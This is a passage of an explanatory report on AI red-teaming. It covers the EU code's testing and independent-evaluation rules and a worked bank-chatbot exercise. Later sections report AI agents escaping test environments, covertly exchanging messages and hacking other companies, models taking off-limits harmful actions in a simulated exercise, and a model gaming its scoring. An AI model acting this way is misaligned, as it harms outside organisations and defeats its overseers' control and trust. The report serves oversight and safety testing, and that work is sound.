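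This is stricter than a general promise to red team. A week of typing questions into a chat window might be enough testing if a company's risk scenario involves a lone novice, but it will not be enough if the scenario involves a criminal group that can fine-tune models and rent computing power. However, the company writes the scenarios, so it has some control over how hard its testers must work.

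The more a company's safety case relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly the company must attack them. For example, a company might argue that its model is safe because a filter blocks answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. It must test that filter much more thoroughly than a company that argues its model lacks the biological knowledge to give such answers. The tests should include jailbreaks and fine-tuning intended to remove the model's refusals. Testers must also consider whether anyone has already got past the safeguards and whether the safeguards are likely to become less effective. As well as testing the safeguards, the company must meet a separate measure that requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

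The evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, a record of designing a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. For biological risks, a company might pair a machine-learning engineer with a virologist, since the engineer may not recognise a dangerous answer and the virologist may not know how to make the model produce one.

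Teams must have "adequate" access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Many developers have a "helpful-only" version, which has had little or no training to refuse requests. Where appropriate, testers should also be able to see the model's written reasoning and its internal calculations. The words "as appropriate" come before the whole list, so a company could argue that they also apply to the version with the fewest safeguards. But the code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, which supports the case for giving testers that version.

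Unlike the other codes, the EU code also gives a figure for testing time. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That time has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests, so a team that spends eight days on preparation and five on analysis has seven left to attack the model. The figure is only an example, so a company could allow less time if it had a good reason, but three days would be hard to justify.

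In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They criticise the code for calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The code does name several kinds of access, but the criticism is largely fair because the company initially decides which of them a test needs.

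### What happens to the results

Signatories must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time they release the model. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, an explanation of how the testers obtained them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The random samples make it harder for a company to show the regulator only its model's best behaviour.

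Under the Code, the public gets less information than the regulator. Companies must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The White House commitments of 2023 promised the public more, but did not commit companies to giving a regulator the full results.

A company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. As in the Seoul commitments, the company writes its own criteria, but the EU code requires it to define measurable levels of risk for the main dangers, leave a margin for errors such as weak elicitation, and justify its decision to the AI Office. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

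### Who counts as an independent evaluator

Signatories must test a model themselves and also ensure that qualified independent external evaluators test it for each systemic risk. The code defines "independent external" evaluators as those with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on related companies. Evaluators must also reach their conclusions free from the company's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

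This definition requires more than being outside the company's staff. A consultancy that earned 80% of its income from one developer would almost certainly be financially dependent on it. An evaluator that charged the same developer a fee but had many other clients would probably qualify, because it could accept the fee without depending on it. The code does not set a percentage of income above which an evaluator counts as dependent.

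Outside evaluators must also have relevant expertise and suitable information security, and agree to protect any confidential information they need to see. The company must give them the same standard of access, information and time as its own testers. It may not store or analyse what they type into the model, or what the model answers, without their permission. Otherwise it could watch the attacks and patch the model against those prompts before the evaluators finished. Evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to their confidentiality agreements.

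After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise a safe harbour, under which they may not sue these evaluators or cut off their access because of their testing or what they publish, provided that the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. Signatories can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days after learning of it.

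### How wide the exemptions are

A company can skip outside evaluation before release if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Each exemption applies to one risk at a time, so a model might need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The company must still run its own tests in either case.

A model must meet three conditions to count as similarly safe. It must not create a materially different route to harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. And it must have no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to make it materially more dangerous than the reference model.

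Suppose outside evaluators have tested a model called Alder 4, the AI Office has received its report, and the model scored 70 on a biology benchmark. The company then plans four more releases:

| New model | What has changed | Does it need outside testing for biological risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 4 Mini | It is cheaper and scores 55 | No, if its safeguards are no weaker |
| Alder 4.1 | It scores 71 | Probably not, if the company can show that the gain does not materially increase the risk |
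| Alder 4 Lab | It scores 70 but can operate a DNA synthesiser | Yes, because there is a new route to harm |
| Alder 5 | It scores 85 | Yes |

These results are mostly sensible. Outside evaluators are scarce, and testing Alder 5 is a better use of their time than testing Alder 4 Mini. The weak point is the condition about *known* differences. Suppose the company trains Alder 4 Mini to be friendlier and unintentionally makes it easier to jailbreak. The benchmarks measure what the model can do, so they would not reveal the problem. The company's own testers might find it, but if they didn't, the company could truthfully say it knew of no difference, and nobody outside the company would test the model before release.

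Small gains could also add up. If Alder 4.1 could serve as the reference model for Alder 4.2, and so on, a company might gain ten points in ten steps without any outside testing. The code seems designed to prevent this, because a newly released reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment, and an exempted model arguably has not. The code would be clearer if it required outside evaluation of every reference model.

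A model released before the code's publication can be a reference model if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The drafting chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. A company could therefore compare a new model with one that independent evaluators never tested to the code's standard. This matters less as time passes, because a new flagship model will usually be more capable than anything from mid-2025.

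The exemption for companies that fail to find an evaluator is more likely to affect flagship models. A company must make "early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still fails to appoint one, it can go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose the company opens such a call for Alder 5 and three groups apply. A university laboratory lacks the necessary information security, a consultancy depends on the company for most of its income, and a non-profit organisation is well qualified but has no free staff until after the planned launch. The company could plausibly say that it had failed to appoint anyone, and the exemption does not clearly require it to wait for the non-profit. The company also chooses the launch date. A call of 20 working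 days followed by 20 working days of testing takes eight weeks, so starting the search only a month before launch would make failure much more likely.

The AI Office can use the word "early" as grounds to object, and the company must explain in its report why it used the exemption. The company must also allow for the uncertainty, which could mean that a model close to its own risk limit no longer passes. Even so, the exemption is wide enough to cover a company that does not try very hard. How often companies can use it will depend mainly on whether the AI Office challenges weak excuses.

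### What the Commission can do about it

The duties in Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and describes them in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

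The AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions and to use these powers when talking is not enough. It has also opened a secure channel where people who work with developers can report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee could report, for example, that the company had cut a red-team exercise short.

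The office may not have enough people to check everything companies send it. The drafting chairs wanted it to have 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

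Outside testing was one of the first subjects the office asked about. In October 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's information requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient.

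Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

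### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the break-outs because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. An investigation would have to address the lawyers' argument, which could limit how far the EU can supervise red teaming.

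The Commission takes a broader view of its powers. It told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the legal powers exist, but says the AI Office needs political support and resources to use them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus. He pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

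The exemption probably means that the Commission can require evidence of earlier testing once a model is on the market, but has less power over how the company carried out the tests. It cannot sensibly mean that a company may skip testing before release. Recital 114 calls for model evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and a duty to test before release would be pointless if the Commission could never ask about it.

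Suppose a model escapes from a test environment in March and the company releases it in June. The Commission could then ask whether the company had properly assessed the risk of further escapes. If the company instead abandons the model in April, the Commission's case is much weaker, because the model never became a product. Yet the March escape could do the same damage in either case.

Two details may help the Commission. First, under its guidelines, a company can put a model "on the market" without selling it, if it uses the model in internal processes essential to a service it provides to others. A developer that uses an unreleased model to run part of its public chatbot might therefore already have duties under Article 55. Second, the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an accidental escape,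 but a regulator could argue that a test became a real-world one when the model reached another company's systems.

The code covers the same issues more directly. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout development, to use sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the risk of a model copying itself to outside systems, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept such commitments. This would be a good way to establish what went wrong. It might not justify a fine, though, because the code is a way of complying with the Act and probably cannot extend it to activities the Act exempts. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European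 Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

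## How is a red-teaming exercise carried out?

Except for the EU's, the codes largely let developers decide how to run a red-teaming exercise. Microsoft and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of their methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI works with outside testers. Both predate the models now on sale. Among official guides, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) gives the most practical detail, with 15 steps from approving the exercise to checking the fixes.

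Suppose a bank is about to launch a chatbot that runs on another company's model, answers customers' questions and can look up their balances. The bank wants to know whether a stranger could get the chatbot to reveal information about a customer.

### Deciding what to look for

The exercise starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how they might do it and who would suffer. For each area of testing, OpenAI tries to ask "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The bank might answer that a fraudster who knows a customer's name could get her balance from the chatbot, then phone her and use the balance to pose as the bank.

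Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible damage and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. A team that starts from a favourite attack can prove that it works without learning anything that matters to a customer. Teams can also rule out some tests by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may contain too little knowledge about weapons to need testing for that risk, while a model needs more careful testing when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a novel.

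Microsoft's team found that simple attacks written by hand often worked as well as attacks that calculate a harmful input mathematically, and real attackers are more likely to use the simple ones because they require few resources. Researchers have put a lot of effort into the mathematical attacks, which usually require full access to the model, and a common mistake in red teaming is to assume that attackers will be this sophisticated.

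Teams can also overlook harm that occurs without an attacker. Microsoft's testers sometimes play ordinary users, such as a distressed person asking a chatbot for advice. In another operation, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it by accident than when an attacker has worked to produce it. At the bank, a man sorting out his late mother's account might receive another customer's details without trying to trick anyone.

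Some threats are hard to imitate. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, points out that a company may lack a real attacker's time, money and specialist knowledge. Acting out the whole crime may also be too dangerous or unethical. Most serious harm takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. Knowing a customer's balance is of little use to a fraudster who cannot get past the bank's other checks, so the team should ask how much the chatbot adds to what he could already do.

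No team can test everything people might type. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests that testers, product managers, risk managers and experts in the field draw up attack scenarios together, then choose those most likely to succeed or to do the most damage. If the team decides not to test a high-risk scenario for legal or ethical reasons, it should still include the scenario in its report, because readers could otherwise assume that the system was tested for it and passed.

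### Choosing the testers and the version

In the Japanese guide, an "attack planner/conductor" designs and runs the attacks with help from experts on the system and its field. This person should be independent of the manager responsible for the product. The bank might hire a security specialist to lead the work, with support from a fraud investigator and someone who has worked in its call centre.

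The right mix of expertise depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized areas such as natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. A team of security specialists could have missed much of what mattered in DALL-E 3, so it makes sense to settle the threat model before recruiting testers.

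The company also has to choose which version of the system to test, and each choice has a drawback:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do, while there is still time to change its training | It can be awkward to use, so testers may underestimate it, and the results soon go out of date |
| Model with some safeguards | Whether it refuses harmful requests | Customers will get something different |
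| Nearly finished product | Whether filters and other protections around the model work | It may lack the monitoring and account bans of the real service |
| Released product | How the whole service stands up to attack | Customers are already using it |

Ahmad and colleagues set out these trade-offs and conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose of the exercise. The usual error is to test one version and present the results as evidence about another. If the bank tests its chatbot in March and changes the underlying model in May, the March results may be weak evidence about the product it launches in June.

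Exercises also differ in how much the testers know about the system. In black-box testing they know nothing about its internal design, like an outside attacker, while in white-box testing they have full information about it. The bank can show its testers the design of everything it built, but it does not own the model, so it will probably have to treat that part as a black box.

A red-teaming exercise should test the whole system, because a secure model can be part of an insecure product. In one Microsoft operation, a video-processing application contained an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have given an attacker access to internal resources. Testers would have missed this flaw if they had only prompted the model.

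Finally, the bank must decide whether to attack the live service or a copy. Attacks can slow a live service down or set off alarms, and they can damage a system that learns from its users. A copy is safer but may behave differently. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises agreeing beforehand when to stop, whom to tell about an urgent flaw and what to do if a real attack happens during the exercise. Afterwards, somebody must close the testers' accounts and switch any disabled defences back on, or the bank will be less secure than it was before the exercise.

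### Making the attempts

Testers looking for unknown risks can usually explore freely, while those checking a known risk get specific scenarios and a set format for their findings. Their tools also affect what they find. An ordinary chat window is closest to what customers will see, a direct connection to the model lets testers run thousands of scripted attempts, and a platform that shows several answers side by side makes inconsistencies easier to spot.

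The Japanese guide recommends three stages. Testers first try a broad range of known attacks on the model to find its weaknesses. They then adapt the ones that worked to the particular system. Finally, they attack the complete system and follow the consequences. At the bank, they would find out at this stage whether the chatbot had retrieved a real balance or made one up.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. The team should decide in advance what counts as a success and how many times to repeat each attempt. Otherwise, testers may be tempted to stop at a convenient point. Suppose the bank's team writes 100 prompts and tries each one 20 times, which makes 2,000 attempts.

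Testers also need to keep good records. OpenAI asks them to save the conversation, give the finding a category and risk level, and explain how they chose that level. Without the exact wording and the system version, engineers may be unable to reproduce the problem, and nobody will be able to check whether they have fixed it.

### Grading the answers

The bank now has 2,000 transcripts. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, so the bank uses an automatic grader, another language model with instructions on what counts as a violation. The grader flags 120 transcripts. Human reviewers read those and confirm 90 violations. In the other 30, the chatbot did nothing wrong. For example, it only gave a tester the balance of the tester's own account.

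The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total, so the confirmed rate is 90 out of 2,000, or 4.5%. If the bank had relied on the grader alone, it would have reported 6%. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that automated tools often count failed attacks as successes and advises having experts check the results by hand.

A team that only checks the flagged transcripts will miss the opposite error. The grader passed 1,880 transcripts, and some of those may contain violations too. The reviewers read a random 200 of them and find 2. In one, the chatbot declined to discuss Ms Khan's mortgage, which told the tester that Ms Khan had a mortgage. The calculation then runs as follows:

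- 2 violations in 200 transcripts is 1%
- 1% of 1,880 is about 19 missed violations
- 90 confirmed plus 19 missed makes about 109
- 109 out of 2,000 is a rate of about 5.4%

This estimate is rough because it depends on only two cases. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 67 missed violations, which would put the true rate anywhere between 4.6% and 7.9%. Reading more of the unflagged transcripts would narrow the range. This is probably practical for the bank, since the 320 transcripts read so far took reviewers about 27 hours.

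Very different problems can also produce the same rate. The 90 confirmed violations might come from 5 prompts that each worked 18 times out of 20, which would suggest a few specific weaknesses that engineers could fix. They might instead come from 90 prompts that each worked once, which would suggest that almost any approach will work if a fraudster keeps trying. The rate is 4.5% in both cases, so the bank should also report how many prompts worked at least once.

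Automatic graders are better at some subjects than others. In January 2025, Microsoft's team found that language models could reliably recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team turned to specialists. Models have improved a lot in specialist subjects since then. Before relying on a newer grader, a company can compare a sample of its decisions with those of experts, as the bank did. Experts may struggle as well. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is.

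### Ranking and repairing what the testers found

How often a type of violation occurs is a separate question from how severe it is. Suppose that 70 of the bank's 90 confirmed violations reveal only that somebody is a customer, 18 reveal a balance and 2 reveal a full list of transactions. The 2 that reveal transactions are probably the most urgent, even though they are the rarest.

Harmful answers are often harder to rank than traditional security flaws. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a traditional flaw is usually reproducible and explainable, and its severity is fairly easy to assess. When a model gives a harmful answer, the team may not know how often the prompt produces it, why it does so, which other prompts would do the same, or whether everyone would agree that the answer is harmful.

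Testers sometimes find problems that do not break any existing rule. The company then has to decide whether to write a new policy or change what it wants the model to do. For example, OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. This could help with fraud, and it was not how the product should behave. OpenAI built safeguards and a test to detect when the model departed from its approved voices.

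At Microsoft, the red team only identifies problems, and the teams that make the products fix them. Testers can therefore concentrate on attacking, while people who know the product make the repairs. But those repairs can be delayed by work on new features. Gillespie and colleagues note that it is unclear how many of the problems found by red teams have been fixed.

The Japanese guide recommends making repairs in stages. The bank could switch off balance lookups the same day, add a filter the following week, and then redesign the system so that the chatbot can reach only the logged-in customer's records. The redesign is the best repair because it would work even if the model misbehaved. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model with access to private information will reveal it if the model also receives untrusted text.

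The reporting stage of the Japanese procedure looks weak. The attack planner writes up the results, but the product manager then writes the final report, assesses the effect on the business and plans the repairs. This manager also oversees the release schedule, so has a reason to describe a flaw as minor. The bank could reduce this risk by also sending the attack planner's own report to senior management.

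### Retesting and reporting

After the repair, testers should retry each successful attack more than once. Suppose a prompt worked in 3 of 20 attempts. Even without a repair, a single retry would fail 85% of the time, and the bank might think it had solved the problem. Twenty failures in a row would be much better evidence, because without a repair that would happen only about 4% of the time.

The team should also try new attacks, since engineers may have blocked the old wording without removing the weakness, or may have created a new weakness. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair for this reason. Ordinary requests are worth checking too, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss anybody's balance would pass the test but be useless to customers.

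The Japanese guide has the company disband the red team once management approves the repair plan, before the follow-up check. The company can run another exercise "if necessary", but the people who understood the original attacks may no longer be available, and their successors would have to rely on the records.

OpenAI turns some red-teaming findings into automated tests that it can easily rerun on each new version of a system. For DALL-E 3, it took prompts from its red teamers, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. Because GPT-4 both wrote the prompts and judged the results, the tests could miss a kind of request that it did not recognise as harmful.

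An internal report should let someone else understand and repeat the work. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends including the dates, the conditions, the scenarios, the successful attacks and why the team considered them successful, and whether the people running the system noticed the attacks. The company should restrict access to the report because it would help an attacker.

A public account can be informative without including the attacks. OpenAI has disclosed details of its red teaming in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose which versions they tested and when, what they tested for, the testers' backgrounds and a few examples that affected decisions. The bank could explain that three specialists made 2,000 attempts on the April version, that about 5.4% succeeded, and that it then limited which records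 the chatbot could reach. Customers would learn almost nothing if the bank said only that it had red teamed its chatbot extensively.

### The main kinds of tester

Companies can give this work to different groups of people, or to other models. The choice affects the cost of an exercise and what it is likely to miss:

| Who tests | Cost | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | High, and few are available | Dangerous answers that other people could not judge | Problems outside their own field |
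| In-house team | Salaries, but little time lost on briefing outsiders | Flaws in early versions and in the system around the model | Harms that staff do not experience or the company does not list |
| Paid crowd | Low per attempt, plus supervision | Common failures, through large numbers of attempts | Anything that takes expertise to provoke or recognise |
| Public competition or bounty | Organisation, prizes and access to the model | Unexpected uses, and failures in other languages and cultures | Harms that earn no points or reward |
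| Other AI models | Low per attempt after setup | Variations on known attacks, and how often each one works | New kinds of harm and subtle mistakes |

Domain experts matter most when a model's answers are hard to judge. For example, OpenAI brought in scientists to assess how well its o1 models could plan biological experiments. But knowledge about weapons is often secret, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a developer may be unable to get it. Experts who test an unreleased model also get a head start on their competitors in research or business. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies sometimes reward experts with prestige, free use of the model or job prospects instead of money, which presumably limits who can afford to take part. The terms on which outsiders work also affect their independence.

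An in-house team can start testing months before outsiders get access and continue through many rounds of fixes. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) lists three criticisms of relying on such teams: they may know too much about what they are testing, they use the developer's categories of harm rather than ones users might suggest, and their members are too similar. All three could apply at the bank. Employees who helped design the chatbot know which questions it is supposed to handle and may never think to ask the ones a confused customer would.

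Paid crowds can make many attempts to get harmful answers from a model. For its 2022 study, Anthropic told several hundred untrained workers to "make the AI behave badly" and also had them judge whether the answers were harmful. Using the same people for both jobs saves money, but untrained workers cannot tell whether a recipe for a toxin would work. Getting a harmful answer also often takes more skill now than it did in 2022, because newer models are harder to trick.

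Public exercises such as the DEF CON event bring in people a company would not think to hire. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that these exercises are useful because ordinary people use systems in ways that experts do not expect, and notice failures in their own languages and cultures. But volunteers take a lot of organising and depend on companies to provide access and act on the results. Bounties and competitions also steer people towards whatever earns a reward. If the bank paid £500 for a leaked balance and nothing for rude or misleading advice, most of the reports it received would be about leaked balances.

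Automated red teaming also dates to 2022, when Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model test another. Microsoft now uses an open-source toolkit called PyRIT, which can vary prompts, carry on an attack over several turns and score the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that Microsoft had too many products to test them all by hand. The toolkit also makes it practical to run an attack hundreds of times and measure how often it works, though attackers can download it too.

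The Japanese guide distinguishes tools that replay a library of known attacks from AI agents that receive a goal and devise their own attacks. Replaying known attacks is thorough but cannot reveal a new type of weakness. Agents sometimes find routes that experts had not considered, although in early 2025 they needed a lot of tuning by experienced users. AI agents have become far more capable since then, so agent-based red teaming has probably improved more than any other kind.

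Combining several kinds of tester usually makes sense. The bank's fraud investigator might write 10 realistic scenarios, from which a model could produce 100 variations and run each 20 times. She could then read the strangest transcripts and write new scenarios. Leaving her out would save a few days of her time, but it would limit the tests to the model's existing knowledge of fraud.

### Whose values decide what counts as harm

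Graders need a written definition of what counts as unacceptable output. At Microsoft, the red team works with the Office of Responsible AI to define categories of harmful content. OpenAI compares findings with its usage policies and its written description of how its models should behave, and acknowledges that outside testers may disagree with it about what is acceptable.

These decisions can greatly change the results. If the bank decides that the chatbot may reveal who its customers are, 70 of the 90 confirmed violations no longer count, and the confirmed rate drops from 4.5% to 1% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A woman hiding from a violent husband who knows where she used to bank might object to that decision, but she is unlikely to be consulted.

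Gillespie and colleagues compare red teaming to content moderation in the early days of social media. Platforms first relied on their own employees to decide which posts to remove, partly by gut feeling, and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. AI companies readily admit that their models can produce harmful content, but they rarely explain how they decide what is harmful or whether their teams are the right people to judge.

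Safeguards can still work for people other than their designers. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well from English to the other three languages, even though the later stages of training had used only English. However, all four languages are widely used, and the team was checking for harms it had already defined. An answer that seems harmless in one culture could be a serious insult or a political provocation in another, and a translated test might not reveal that.

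Schwartz and colleagues recommend recruiting testers more widely, asking them what they consider harmful, and having them describe their own backgrounds so that readers can take these into account. In its pilot evaluation, NIST collected both the judgements of expert annotators and the impressions of people who had used the systems. Where the two differ, a company can learn something that a single score would hide. The company still has to choose which view to act on, but broader consultation makes that choice better informed.

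### What the work does to testers

Red teamers may spend their days pretending to be abusers, racists or terrorists and reading the model's answers. More skilled testers see worse material. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with content moderation, where some workers have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Unlike content moderators, red teamers also have to invent harmful requests themselves. Acting against their own moral beliefs can cause guilt and distress, which psychologists call moral injury.

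Gillespie and colleagues found little research on red teamers, so nobody knows how common these problems are. Much of the concern is based on a comparison with moderators, which fits some red-teaming jobs better than others. The bank's testers, who try to extract account balances, face much less risk than people who test whether a model will help somebody abuse a child.

Companies can warn testers about disturbing material, let them refuse topics, encourage breaks and provide counselling. Microsoft's team has procedures for stepping away from the work, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent and fair pay. But testers may not use the help offered if they worry about their jobs or have signed confidentiality agreements that make it hard to talk about their working conditions. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who called an event safe because nobody had visited the therapists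 on call.

The support and protection red teamers receive depend heavily on their employment status. A permanent employee at a large company usually has job security and may have access to counselling, while a crowdworker or volunteer gets whatever the organiser chooses to provide. Companies are moving some of this work to outside contractors, often overseas, where it is harder to trace the workers and enforce their rights.

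Automation could reduce the amount of disturbing material that people have to read, but Gillespie and colleagues worry that it could also make the remaining workers easier to overlook. At the bank, reviewers read only 320 of the 2,000 transcripts, but 120 of those are the ones the grader rated worst. In an exercise about violence or abuse, the same arrangement would mean that reviewers work fewer hours but more of what they read is distressing, as a share of the total.

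### How far official guidance goes

The Japanese guide and the American draft are both voluntary but written for different readers. Japan's institute wrote mainly for businesses that build or provide products based on language models, such as the imaginary bank. It revised the guide in March 2025 after a trial of red teaming on a system that looks up documents before answering, and published sample paperwork to go with it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote mainly for developers of the underlying models and focused on deliberate misuse that could threaten public safety.

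Red teaming serves only one of the American draft's seven objectives, which is to measure the risk of misuse. The other six are to identify the risks, plan how to manage them, protect the model from theft, reduce the risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and tell the public how the company manages these risks.

Official guidance is more useful for organising an exercise than for judging the result. For example, Japan's institute tells teams to fix the number of repeats beforehand but lets them choose the number. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* explains this partly by the trouble people have defining what they want to measure, including what it means for an AI system to be "safe". The bank can calculate that 5.4% of attempts succeeded, but it must decide for itself whether that is low enough to launch.

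## Which systems and risks are tested, and which are left out?

The bank's figure of 5.4% covers only one version of a chatbot and one threat. It does not cover next month's update, the unfinished models its supplier's engineers are using, or the harm to a customer who follows the chatbot's bad advice on debt. Every red-teaming exercise leaves things out, and developers mostly decide what. Four choices make the most difference: whether to test the model or the whole product, whether to test updates, whether to test models that only the company's staff use, and how to divide effort between everyday harms and catastrophes.

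### The model or the whole product

Majumdar and colleagues think AI developers focus far too narrowly on the model. They argue that decisions made long before there is a model to attack can cause a system to fail, so they want red teams to question seven stages of the system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For a bank's chatbot, this would include questions that nobody can answer by typing prompts into the model. At the inception stage, a red team might ask why customers need a chatbot to look up balances they can already see in the bank's app. At the data stage, it might ask whose records the chatbot can reach. At retirement, it might ask who deletes the chat logs and whether copies survive in a backup.

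Majumdar and colleagues also want testers to study how AI agents behave together, because some weaknesses appear only when agents interact with one another or with people. They had no experiments to support this in 2025, but OpenAI provided an example a year later. Agents it meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, pooled what they had learned and broke into another company's systems. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed this behavior.

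A test of the model alone can also overstate the danger of the finished product. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the computers around it during a hacking exercise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But a red team that attacked only ChatGPT would have learned little about what the model might do inside OpenAI without them.

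Examining all seven stages overlaps with ordinary risk management, and a promise to do it would be even harder to check than a promise to probe a model. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI, and that developers still lack many of the necessary tools. No single company could do all the work either, since the bank cannot inspect its supplier's training data and the supplier cannot examine every product its customers build. A more modest rule, that whoever assembles the finished product must test it, would catch a lot of what model testing misses. Canada's code does not require this, because it leaves red teaming to developers.

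### New models and later updates

The codes focus on major launches. The White House commitments of 2023 cover only models more powerful than a set standard, and the EU code exempts many lesser releases from outside testing. But updates can change a model's behaviour a great deal even when they add no new abilities, so a lack of new abilities is not a good reason to skip testing.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported how several Claude models behaved in a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by attacking something off limits. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Mythos 5.1. The result for Mythos 5 therefore did not apply to Mythos 5.1, and the next update might raise the rate.

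Behaviour can also change quickly during training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model had learned to game its scoring.

A product can get worse without an update. Majumdar and colleagues point out that many organisations track basic technical measures but do not check whether accuracy gradually falls or bias grows as the training data becomes outdated. If the bank raises its overdraft fee in January, a chatbot that still quotes the old fee will mislead customers even if no one attacks it.

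Repeating the whole red-teaming exercise for every update would be expensive. A company that updates its model every two weeks would need 26 exercises a year. A compromise is to rerun old attacks automatically after each update, as OpenAI does with some of its red-team findings. Human testers would return when an update adds a tool, a source of data or a lot of new training, though someone would still have to decide which updates need their attention.

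### Public releases and internal use

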